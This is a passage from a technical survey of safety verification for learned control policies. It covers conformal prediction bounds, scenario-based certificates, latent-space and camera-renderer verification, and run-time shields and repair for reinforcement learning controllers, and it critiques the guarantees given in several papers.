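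The trajectory score gave nearly the same result as the union bound in most settings and a worse one on the two-dimensional drone task. Ma and colleagues explain that the trained systems had similar error bounds at every step, so the best weights were almost equal.

### The highest possible guarantee

Suppose all 2,000 starting states are verified. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts √(ln 40 / 4,000) ≈ 0.030, and Theorem 1 gives

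(1 − 0.030) · 0.9 · 0.95 ≈ 0.83.

With these settings, ReCORS can't guarantee a safety probability above 83%, however safe the policy is. Even infinitely many starting states would raise this limit only to 0.9 · 0.95 = 85.5%. A 99% guarantee requires both α and δ to be much smaller. With α = 0.005 and δ = 0.001, the theorem requires about 234,000 verified starting states with no failures.

Hoeffding's inequality is also loose when nearly every start passes. If all 2,000 pass, an exact binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that at least 99.85% of all starts would pass, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 97%.

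The factor 1 − δ in the theorem is a separate problem. An unlucky sample of starts can make V/N far too high, and multiplying by 0.95 doesn't correct for that. The bound makes sense only if it is said to hold with 95% confidence, and then it doesn't need the extra factor.

### Average coverage and coverage for every start

Theorem 1 assumes that the conformal guarantee holds "for every fixed initial state". Split conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee, because its miss rate is an average over initial states. Barber and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall. The predictions could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else.

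The assumption of at least 90% coverage for every start is even stronger in deterministic environments such as CartPole. Once the tube's radii are fixed, the trajectory from a given start either stays inside the tube or doesn't, so coverage for that start is either 100% or 0%. The assumption therefore requires the tube to contain the trajectory from every start.

No method can supply the missing guarantee from data alone. Barber and colleagues restate a known result that if a method guarantees coverage at every point for every possible distribution, its intervals must have infinite average length at almost every point of a continuous input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version in which the predicted set must contain any given value with probability at least 1 − α. A finite sample can't rule out unusual behaviour at a point it doesn't include, as with the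 faulty band in the one-number system.

A weaker aim is to keep the miss rate at or below 10% in every group of starts that makes up at least a tenth of the total. An overall miss rate of 1% guarantees this, because even if all the misses were in one such group, they would be at most 0.01/0.1 = 10% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this with substantially shorter intervals. Shorter intervals become possible only if the groups are restricted in advance, for example to starts that are close together.

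Average coverage is still enough for a valid bound on safety. A run is safe if its start is verified and its trajectory stays in the tube. The probability of both is at least the probability of the first minus the probability that the trajectory leaves the tube:

P(safe for K steps) ≥ p − α ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)) − α.

Subtracting α allows for the possibility that every miss happens from a verified start. Suppose half of all starts are verified, and the trajectory leaves the tube from one start in ten. If all the misses come from verified starts, only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of starts are both verified and covered. Multiplying would give 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45, which is too high.

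The table compares the two bounds for the settings in the ReCORS experiments.

| Share of 2,000 starts verified | Theorem 1 | Bound that subtracts α |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Theorem 1 gives a lower figure when more than about 72% of starts are verified, because its unnecessary factor of 0.95 lowers the figure by more than the mistake raises it. The strongest ReCORS results therefore don't depend on the faulty assumption, but values below about 0.59 overstate the guarantee supported by the data.

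The corrected bound still averages over calibration sets. With 900 calibration trajectories and the trajectory score, the miss rate for a particular calibration set is at most about 11.7% with 95% confidence. If every start is verified, the safety probability is at least 0.970 − 0.117 ≈ 0.85, with 90% confidence overall.

### Sampling without a surrogate

The calibration step already runs the policy 1,000 times in the real environment. If none of those runs is unsafe, the overall failure probability is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, whereas the ReCORS bound still allows 17%. The surrogate is still useful for training, and it can help identify starting states that look risky before anyone runs the policy from them.

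Conformal prediction can also bound safety violations directly, without bounding a model's error. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) describes a score that adds up a trajectory's violations of the specification and is zero only if there are none. The method then bounds the score of the next trajectory.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, combine counting failures with training the policy. Their method tests a policy in simulation from random starts within an ellipsoid. If the number of runs is fixed in advance, 459 runs without a failure show with 99% confidence that the probability of a violation is at most 1%. The method then enlarges the ellipsoid and adapts the policy to it. If a test fails, it adds the failed runs to the training data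 and tries again.

For CartPole, the final ellipsoid was 6.14 times as large as the one a mathematical certificate based on a linear model could cover. For a quadrotor with 12 state dimensions, it was 224 times as large. All four conventionally trained policies failed the test on both tasks, with violation rates from 2.55% to 47.62% on the original ellipsoids. Training took about 2.5 hours for CartPole and 14 hours for the quadrotor on 1,000 processor cores.

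Repeated testing weakens the stated confidence unless the method accounts for it, as checking many boxes separately does in RF-ProVe. If 50 policies that violate the limit were each tested independently, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 39%.

### Fitting a certificate to the samples

Counting works only if the runs are independent of whatever they test. If an optimiser has adjusted a certificate to fit the same runs, a low failure count may just reflect the fitting. The scenario approach corrects for this. Suppose an optimiser sets d parameters of a convex problem using N random scenarios, and k of the scenarios violate the result. The probability of a new violation is then at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if

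C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k + d − 1 and C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. More parameters or more violations give a larger ε.

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) applies this to barrier certificates. In the title, "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ and "approximately" to the tolerated violation rate ε. A neural network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, and two linear functions of these numbers each mark out a safe region. One region is a conservative estimate that grows outwards from the starting states, and the other is a permissive estimate that shrinks inwards. States between the two are "tentatively unsafe", and a second phase of training concentrates on starting states that lead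 to them.

The tests used CartPole and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001. The table gives the lower and upper limits on the violation probability. Of the other methods, curriculum adversarial training, which deliberately disturbs the agent, had the lowest upper limit.

| Task | After the first phase | After the second phase | Ordinary training instead | Curriculum adversarial training instead |
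|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| CartPole | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.21 to 0.43 | 0.10 to 0.19 |

The second phase greatly reduced the upper limits, but even the best one allows a violation in about one run in seven. The figures are probably also too low. Prashant and Easwaran calculate them with a simplified formula,

ε = (k + d − 1 + √(2(k + d − 1) ln(1/δ))) / N,

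which does not follow from the theorem. For two parameters and no violations, it gives 0.47%, while the theorem requires 0.92%. With ten parameters and 100 violations, it gives about 15% and the theorem about 21%.

The scenario approach also works if engineers know the equations of motion but not how disturbances such as wind are distributed. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) requires a barrier certificate to hold for every state and every sampled disturbance. The method doesn't need a surrogate, and the samples only have to represent the disturbances.

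*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to unlimited time. The system first has to reach a set that no disturbance can push it out of. If each step goes as required with probability at least 1 − ε, the system reaches this set within K steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. For ε = 0.001 and K = 50, this lower bound is about 95%.

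### When the guarantees stop holding

Further training after calibration invalidates the tube, because the new policy produces different trajectories. The effect can be severe if other people or vehicles react to the policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car planning its path around a pedestrian who moves away from it. The car repeatedly updated its plan using a tube around the pedestrian's predicted path, with a target coverage of 90%. When each tube was built from data collected under the previous plan, coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the plans stopped changing much. Coverage also collapsed when the tube was built from the first round alone.

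Their correction enlarges the tube by the furthest that a change of plan could move the pedestrian. This creates a circular problem, since the new plan depends on the radius of the tube and the radius depends on the new plan. If a change in the radius can shift the other agents' paths by at most κ times as much, with κ below 1, the solution for a shrinking tube is

new radius = (q + κ · old radius) / (1 + κ),

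where q is the radius that the latest data would give. In a quadrotor test with κ = 0.6, an old radius of 8 metres and q = 1.31 metres gave a new radius of 3.82 metres. After five rounds the radius was about 1 metre, and coverage had stayed above 90%. The correction needs a limit on how strongly the other agents react, so it brings back an assumption about the transitions that conformal prediction was meant to avoid. In the quadrotor test, the uncorrected methods also avoided every collision, because the other drones had learned to keep out of the way.

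A change in the environment has a similar effect even if the policy stays the same. By the simulation lemma, a change of 0.01 in total variation distance at each step could reduce a guarantee of 0.83 over 50 steps to 0.33. Even if only the starting states change, and deployment uses just a tenth of the original starting distribution, a tube with a 10% miss rate could miss every time.

Curcio and colleagues' two first-stage quadrotor policies passed the statistical test on the original ellipsoid, but neither completed its route in a more realistic simulator. The final policies, trained on the larger ellipsoid, also flew a real quadrotor, even with a large fan blowing at it. Training on a wider range of conditions evidently helped, but the 1% limit still applies only to the simulator that produced the samples.

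These guarantees remain valid when a policy has very rare failures, but they provide almost no information about those failures. The CartPole policy that König and colleagues found to fail 12 times in 100 million starts would almost certainly pass every test described here. To reduce the miss rate to one in a million, conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 calibration trajectories. Collecting them on a single physical cart, at 2.5 seconds each, would take 29 days of continuous running.

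## Approximating high-dimensional states and camera images

Camera images contain far too many numbers for a grid. Even a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072.

Besides the number of inputs, camera images pose the problem that no formula gives the image for a state. The image depends on the scenery, light and weather as well as on the vehicle's position. A network verifier can handle a specified set of images, such as a photograph and every image that differs slightly from it, but in a closed loop the verifier must cover every image the camera could produce from a set of states. Limiting each pixel to a range of values helps little, because almost all the images within those ranges are noise that no camera would produce. Lidar gives fewer readings, but they jump whenever a beam moves past the edge of an obstacle.

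Some researchers compress the state and the sensor readings into a few numbers and verify the system in that smaller space. Others replace the camera with a learned network that turns a state into an image.

### Verifying in a compressed space

An encoder is a network that compresses a long list of numbers into a short one, the latent state z. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) build a finite model from latent states and map its verification results back to the original system.

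A latent state may not determine the next one, because two states with the same latent state can move to states with different latent states. In an example from the paper, the state has two coordinates, with x′ = x + y and y′ = 0.1x − y, and the encoder keeps only their sum, z = x + y. The next latent state is then z′ = 1.1x. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have z = 1, but the first moves to z = 1.1 and the second to z = 0. If x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the latent state after z = 1 can be any value in [0, 1.1]. The latent dynamics must therefore return a set of next latent states.

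The method works as follows:

1. Train the encoder on recorded transitions, together with a decoder and a rough model of the latent dynamics. The verifier doesn't rely on the decoder or the rough model.
2. Translate the unsafe set and the goal into the latent space.
3. Fit a Gaussian process that predicts the next latent state from z and an extra input c, which stands for the information that the encoder discarded. In the example, c could be x. Another network learns to compute c from the full state.
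4. Divide the latent space into cells and build a finite model, in which each cell's transitions allow for every possible c as well as for the Gaussian process's error.
5. Find the cells from which every path reaches the goal without passing through an unsafe cell. Every original state that encodes into one of these cells is then safe too, with high confidence.

Step 2 has to overestimate the unsafe region and underestimate the goal. It counts a latent state as unsafe if any unsafe state could encode to it, but as part of the goal only if no state outside the goal could. To find where a region maps in the latent space, the method encodes 500,000 sample points from it, draws the smallest convex shape around the results and adds a margin. The stated confidence is at least 99.99%.

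### How an encoder can hide unsafe states

The size of that margin depends on the edge of the encoded region coming from the edge of the original region. An arbitrary encoder can break this rule. Reed and colleagues describe a ReLU network with two inputs whose output is zero except for one peak around (−2, −2) and another around (2, 2). (The printed formula subtracts 2 where it should subtract 1, which would flatten both peaks to zero.)

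Suppose the unsafe set is the square in which both coordinates lie between 1 and 3. Every point on its edge encodes to 0, but its centre, (2, 2), encodes to 1. A calculation that relies on the edge would leave the latent state 1 out of the unsafe set, and the verifier could then certify the centre as safe. The other peak, at (−2, −2), also encodes to 1. If the system is safe around that peak and most of the records come from there, the verifier is more likely to judge the latent state 1 safe, and therefore (2, 2) as well.

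Reed and colleagues therefore constrain the encoder, aiming to make all states with the same latent state form one connected set. Each output must be a convex function of the inputs, and every weight matrix must have full rank. The first layer must also map different inputs to different outputs. The activation functions must be strictly increasing, which rules out ReLU because it turns every negative number into zero.

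These constraints aren't sufficient. The function ln(1 + eˣ) + ln(1 + e⁻ˣ) satisfies all of them, yet it gives x and −x the same value, and its minimum over [−1, 1] is at the midpoint. The paper also mentions a stronger check, that the matrix of the encoder's derivatives has full rank, which this function fails at x = 0. Anyone who relies on the guarantee should run that check as well.

Even a well-behaved encoder can place safe and unsafe states in the same cell. The finite model correctly leaves such a cell uncertified.

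### A robot with 24 range readings

In the largest experiment, a simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its policy, trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, receives 24 lidar-like distance readings and the direction of the goal. The 24 readings and the robot's two position coordinates form a 26-dimensional state, which the encoder compresses to two numbers.

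Over five trials, training the encoder took 503 seconds on average, fitting the Gaussian process took 63 seconds, and building the finite model took 6,239 seconds. The method certified 48% of the latent space by volume.

On a six-dimensional system without obstacles, the latent method proved that every state reaches the goal, and its finite model took about half an hour to build. A coarse finite model in the original six dimensions took 51 minutes and proved this only for states already in the goal. With an obstacle, the latent method certified 47% of states. It also labelled some cells as unable to meet the specification, but this label is unreliable because the method enlarges the unsafe set. Only about 40% of simulated runs from those cells hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal.

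The 26-dimensional robot task is easier than it sounds because the obstacles don't move, so the robot's position determines all 24 readings. The learned latent space looks like a flipped and rescaled map of the room. A system with 26 independent coordinates would lose far more information if it were compressed to two numbers. If someone moved an obstacle, the readings would change and the proof would no longer apply.

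A theorem links the latent model to the original system, but it assumes that the latent dynamics have the smoothness that Gaussian process bounds require. Reed and colleagues treat the true function as lying within 10⁻¹⁰ of a suitably smooth one. No continuous function can stay that close to a lidar reading that jumps. They respond that the set-valued model can bridge a jump by including next states that never occur, which makes the verdicts more conservative. As with other Gaussian process bounds, someone still has to assume a limit on the complexity of the function that bridges the jump.

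### Replacing the camera with a learned renderer

A renderer is a network that takes a state and produces the image a camera would record in that state. Replacing the camera with a renderer gives every part of the closed loop a formula, so the verifier can start from a small box of states and bound the images, then the actions, then the next states.

Early renderers were conditional generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained against a second network that distinguishes their images from real ones. A GAN takes the state and a few random numbers, called latents, as input, so it can produce different images of the same scene. The latents have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which range of them corresponds to, for example, an overcast afternoon. The verifier therefore has to allow for their whole range at every step, which widens the reachable sets.

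*Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the random numbers, so its renderer produces exactly one greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels for each state. Training penalises differences between the rendered and real pixels, and differences between the policy's actions on the two images.

The second penalty can matter much more than image quality. On MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, adding it cut the average action error from 0.248 to 0.018. The gap between real and simulated trajectories fell from 3.05% of the state range to 0.07%, although the pixel error rose slightly. But this penalty makes the renderer specific to one policy. When Geng and colleagues gave it a very large weight, the images became much less accurate while the trajectories stayed close to the real ones. The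 network had learned what this policy responds to, so a retrained policy would need a new comparison with real images.

The table compares the deterministic renderer to a GAN over 20 steps, using the same verifier and the same ten starting boxes per task. The last two columns give the average distance between real and simulated trajectories as a share of the state range.

| Task | Size of the GAN's reachable sets relative to the deterministic renderer's | Deviation, GAN | Deviation, deterministic |
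|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | about 630 times | 5.49% | 0.80% |
| MountainCar | 2 times | 3.52% | 0.07% |
| Pendulum | 4.9 times | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| Braking car | 5.6 times | 5.26% | 4.45% |

With linear relaxation, each box took about 0.65 seconds for the deterministic renderer and 1.2 seconds for the GAN. Star sets gave tighter results but took between 2.5 and 15 minutes per box. Bounding the images and the policy's response to them caused most of the remaining looseness, between 67% and 78% on average, and the equations of motion caused the rest.

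To cover a whole starting set, the tool must cut it into smaller boxes, and the results depend heavily on which dimensions it cuts. In CartPole, the specification limits only the pole's angle, which the cart's velocity hardly affects. But the velocity moves the cart in later images, so uncertainty about it loosens the bounds on later actions. To choose a dimension, Geng and colleagues halve the box along each one in turn, simulate one run from the centre of each half, and pick the dimension for which the two runs' actions differ most. After 800 seconds, this rule left 8% of CartPole's starting set undecided, compared with 22% when the tool cut every dimension at once. On the braking task, with two unknown brake parameters in the state, 56% was still undecided.

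These proofs cover only 20 steps, which is 0.4 seconds of CartPole and two seconds of braking, and they hold only for the rendered images. The paper's first version used conformal prediction to bound the distance between real and simulated trajectories, which would give a calibrated probability. The later version, which contains the results above, measures that distance for trajectories from 20 starting states and leaves the statistical bound for future work.

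### Renderers with physical latents

A deterministic renderer can't represent changes in the light, because it produces only one image for each state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the latents but gives them a physical meaning. In its emergency braking task, the only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. The "safe" verdict therefore covers a range of conditions that an engineer can understand and check.

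The state determines the layout of the image, and the latent changes its appearance. If h is one channel of the network's internal image and z is the latent, the network replaces h with

(1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z),

where γ and β are learned linear functions. Existing verifiers can bound every operation in the network, including this product. They let the sun's altitude change freely between steps, so the reachable sets include runs in which noon turns to dusk within a twentieth of a second. This makes the proof harder to obtain but not less valid.

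In the braking task, a car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. It starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and the policy acts 20 times a second for up to 11.9 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues divide these starting conditions into 10,000 cells and simulate thousands of runs from each cell to look for failures. For the remaining cells, they compute reachable sets forwards in time and split the cells that stay undecided. They then work backwards from a collision to show that the forward sets can't lead to one.

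| Renderer | Verifier | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Best earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | New method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Sun-altitude model, colour | New method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Nearly all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the tool has not yet analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that analysing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

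Most of the failures are due more to the laws of motion than to the policy. With the brakes fully applied, the car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. No policy could stop in time from roughly 32% of the starting grid.

The colour result applies to a modified policy. The original policy estimates distance with an attention network, the kind used in transformers, and Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a smaller convolutional network. In a test limited to ten GPU-hours, the tool verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with the original-sized attention network. But the convolutional network's distance estimates were less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 metres for the attention network.

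The sun-altitude model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN that earlier researchers built for the colour task. On images it had not seen in training, its root-mean-square pixel error was 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.191 for the GAN. This comparison gives the new model an advantage, because it received the true sun altitude for each image, while the GAN's latents stayed at the middle of their range and the GAN had been trained on different images. On a second task, taxiing an aircraft along a runway, the error was 0.032 for the new model and about 0.041 for the GANs. Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat the safety verification for that task.

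An error of 0.118 is large enough that the real image may lie outside the set of images the verifier considered. The renderer's match to the camera was measured, but Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee. The camera images in these tests also came from a driving simulator.

A proof for the real system would need a limit on how much the policy's response to a rendered image can differ from its response to the real one. In the one-number system, if the policy's estimate of the state is wrong by e, the next state is 0.5s − 0.5e, so the system stays within 1.2 as long as e never exceeds 1.2 in size. For a camera, such a limit would have to hold for every state and every kind of weather, but photographs can only sample these conditions.

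### Planning within calibrated bounds

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans a few steps ahead from each new camera image, carries out the first action and plans again. The system looks for plans that remain safe when it allows for errors in its learned model. It doesn't render images or verify a finished policy.

In the safety experiments, an encoder compresses each image of 224 by 224 pixels to 5 or 12 numbers. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so the latent state also includes the change since the previous image. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Conformal prediction then sets three limits:

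- an ellipsoid around each prediction that should contain the true next latent state
- a threshold for a classifier that recognises unsafe latent states, strict enough to catch a chosen share of unsafe images held back for calibration
- a region that contains most of the calibration data, which plans must not leave

The planner chooses a trajectory and feedback rules that correct deviations from it. It adds up the effects of possible prediction errors to form a tube around the trajectory, and requires the whole tube to satisfy the constraints.

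Nath and colleagues tested three simulated tasks with about 35 runs each. A two-jointed arm had to avoid folding too far, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of runs that stayed safe, except in the third column. The planner without tubes uses the same constraints but does not allow for prediction errors. The safety filter is an existing method that uses a learned estimate of danger to override risky actions.

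| Task | With tubes | With tubes, safe and reached the goal | Without tubes | Learned safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 94% | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 89% | 69% | 37% |

The tubes made a large difference on the cube and rope tasks. But there were few runs, and 35 safe runs out of 35 are compatible with a failure probability of up to 8% at 95% confidence. Planning took between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds per step, while the cube and rope training data came from systems running at 20 steps per second. Nath and colleagues also moved a real rope with two robot arms, but used the planner without its safety constraints.

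Their theorem gives a calibrated probability for the real system. The latent state stays inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ, if the errors during planning are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Exchangeability is doubtful because the calibration data come from expert demonstrations, while the planner chooses its own actions. Keeping plans close to the calibration data reduces this mismatch but doesn't remove it. The model was also trained on the same demonstrations, so the errors measured in calibration may be too small.

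The tolerated miss rates were 10% for the arm and the cube and 40% for the rope. If these rates apply to a whole plan, the rope's tube is guaranteed to hold only 60% of the time. If they apply to each step, they add up to more than 100% over the rope's ten-step plan, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the rope. Either way, the theorem covers one plan of five or ten steps, whereas the rope demonstrations last about 80 steps.

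The theorem doesn't account for two other sources of error. The planner computes the tube from a linear approximation of the latent dynamics, which introduces error, and the classifier can miss an unsafe state even when the tube is correct.

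## Using approximate models to shield and repair a policy

A policy that fails verification in a few places may still be worth using. One option is to add a shield, which checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that it can't show to be safe with an action from a backup policy, usually a simple one such as a linear formula. The proof then has to cover only the backup policy and the check, so the main policy can be any network. *RAVE*'s run-time guarantee may rely on such a shield. The other option is to change the policy itself where verification fails.

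A shield has to check whether the backup policy could still recover after the proposed action, not only whether the next state is safe. For example, a car that hasn't hit anything may already be going too fast to stop.

In the one-number system, let the main policy be u = −2.5s, which overshoots, and the backup policy be u = −0.5s, which keeps the state in [−1, 1] once it is there. The surrogate predicts s + u with an error of at most 0.1, and harm still occurs beyond 1.2.

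| State | Proposed action | Possible next states | After one backup step | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.5 | −1.0 to −0.8 | Not needed | Accept |
| 0.7 | −1.75 | −1.15 to −0.95 | −0.675 to −0.375 | Accept |
| 0.8 | −2.0 | −1.3 to −1.1 | Too late | Use −0.4 instead |

### A shield with a Gaussian process

Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, applies this test while the agent is still learning. At every step, the shield does the following:

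1. Draw a small ellipsoid around the measured state to allow for sensor noise.
2. Use the Gaussian process to predict where the proposed action would lead.
3. Predict the following steps, up to a fixed number N, with the backup policy in control. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that allows for disturbances and for the surrogate's own uncertainty.
4. Check that every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region, and that the last one lies inside a set the backup policy never leaves.
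5. If both checks pass, carry out the proposed action. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action.

The system starts inside the backup policy's invariant set, and each accepted action comes with a recovery plan. If the shield rejects the next action, the backup policy continues that plan. Each plan has a small probability of failing, and the guarantee allows for the sum of these probabilities. With a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, the probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is at least 1 − 1,000 · 0.0001 = 90%.

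The theorem assumes that the transition function has a limited slope, that the Gaussian process's error bounds are correct and that the predictions are close to normally distributed. It also assumes that someone supplies the backup policy and its invariant set, which is hard to do without knowing the transitions. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the backup policy came from a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics.

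Another weak point is that Goodall sets the size of the ellipsoids with the formula for a single normally distributed number. At a tolerance of 0.0001, a four-dimensional ellipsoid of that size fails to contain the state with probability 0.0079. A state outside its ellipsoid isn't necessarily unsafe, and the chance of crossing any one flat boundary is still at most 0.0001. But the theorem includes the tolerance only once per plan, even though a plan has many steps and the safe region has several boundaries.

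The table shows average rewards at the end of training, with the percentage of safe runs in brackets. MPS and DMPS are earlier shields that need exact, deterministic transitions, so they ran without noise. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are training methods that limit unsafe behaviour only on average.

| Task | Gaussian process shield | Better of MPS and DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
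| CartPole with a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (100%) | 85.1 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Obstacle in the direct path | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

On the CartPole task, the shielded agent earned less than a fifth as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian. The Hopper result is weaker than its score suggests, because the shield intervened at every step and the learned policy never controlled the robot. The 1,000 points are the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps. The shield also allowed some violations early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data.

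### Learning the backup policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy alongside the main policy, so it doesn't need a ready-made one. The backup policy receives a penalty of 1 for a violation, however late it happens, so minimising the penalty minimises the probability of ever failing. The shield accepts an action if taking it and then following the backup policy keeps the probability of failing below the tolerance for that step. The main policy's training treats a rejected action as having no value, so the policy learns to stop proposing it.

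RECREG can also enforce rules that depend on history. In the video game Seaquest, for example, a submarine that picks up a diver must surface within 30 steps. An automaton with 31 states can represent this rule. In environments with finitely many states, the shield treats the environment's state and the automaton's state as a single state.

RECREG has three versions for such environments. The exact version uses the known transition probabilities to calculate the failure probability by model checking. The model-based version estimates those probabilities by counting transitions and then does the same calculation. The model-free version learns the failure probability from experience, without a surrogate.

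For the model-based version, the simulation lemma gives the accuracy that the counts must reach. The number of visits needed to each pair of state and action is proportional to

(H/ε)² · |S| · ln(|A||S|/δ),

where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε the allowed error in the failure probability, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the allowed chance that the estimates are wrong. With 100 states, four actions, H = 20 and ε = δ = 0.01, this is about four billion visits per pair, before a constant factor. The condition also covers every pair, including the dangerous actions that a working shield would block.

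The safety theorem also has a gap. It requires that the backup policy's failure probability from the initial state be below the overall tolerance, and that the tolerances for the individual steps add up to no more than the overall tolerance. Suppose the overall tolerance is 10% and the first step carries an unavoidable 9% risk. The shield rejects the main policy's action, but the backup policy's action is just as risky. If the system survives, the shield can still accept later actions whose risks add up to nearly 10%, which brings the total to about 18%. Adding the backup policy's initial risk to the sum of the step tolerances gives a valid bound.

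In experiments, the two learned versions reached the required safety level on almost all tasks and fell short mainly on those with many states. The next table compares the exact version with ProbShield, an earlier method that is also given the transitions.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG reward | RECREG safety | ProbShield reward | ProbShield safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 | 95.1% | −26.0 | 99.0% |
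| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 97.8% |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

Each method missed the required level once, by no more than the sampling error. RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield on all four tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's more complicated set of actions, each of which also specifies how to divide the remaining risk among the possible next states.

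For Seaquest, RECREG estimates the failure probability by simulating many possible futures with a neural surrogate, DreamerV3. The surrogate keeps a summary of past observations and learns to predict violations from it, so this version doesn't need the combined state. The guarantee depends on the surrogate being accurate enough, which nobody has proved. RECREG earned more reward than the other methods tested and had a low violation rate.

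### Running the shield only where verification failed

Running a shield at every step can be slow. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies for a simple navigation task and selected five of the best. None of the five collided in 100 test runs, but a verifier found inputs for which each would collide. A full shield prevented all collisions and changed only 5% to 11% of the policies' actions, but it made the policies 31 to 40 times slower.

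Their solution is to find out in advance where the shield is unnecessary:

1. Use ε-ProVe, the sampling tool, to divide the policy's inputs into regions that are probably safe and regions that are not.
2. Check every probably safe region with an exact network verifier, and reclassify any region in which it finds a counterexample.
3. Merge the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000, into fewer and larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
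4. At run time, activate the shield only when the current input is in an unsafe region.

The shield then ran on 29% to 45% of steps, and the slowdown fell to a factor of 13 to 22. Exact verification took about two hours per policy. On a second task, in which a robot navigates without a map, the slowdown fell from a factor of about 4.5 to between 1.5 and 3.6. The researchers skipped the exact check there to save time, so those results have only ε-ProVe's statistical guarantee. The method also needs known transitions, because someone has to specify which actions are unsafe for which inputs.

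### Repairing the policy

A repaired policy needs no shield. Retraining can repair a policy, but it changes the whole network and can introduce new failures elsewhere. Blocking the last action before a failure may not prevent the failure, because the mistake that caused it may have come many steps earlier.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes ReachECO, which searches backwards for the mistake. It works on policies that divide the state space into cells and choose one action per cell, as Trainify's policies do. It requires knowing the transitions well enough to over-approximate them.

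1. Follow the reachable boxes forwards until one of them fails the safety check.
2. Look for a different action in that box that avoids the failure.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for a safe sequence that is one step longer. Repeat this until a sequence works or the search reaches the start.
4. Use a constraint solver to combine the repairs, since two of them may need different actions in the same cell. The solver prefers actions close to the original ones.
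5. Change only the affected cells, and resume verification from the earliest step that the change could affect.

If the method returns a repaired policy, that policy is provably safe up to the horizon, or for unlimited time if the reachable sets stop growing. Otherwise the result is "unknown".

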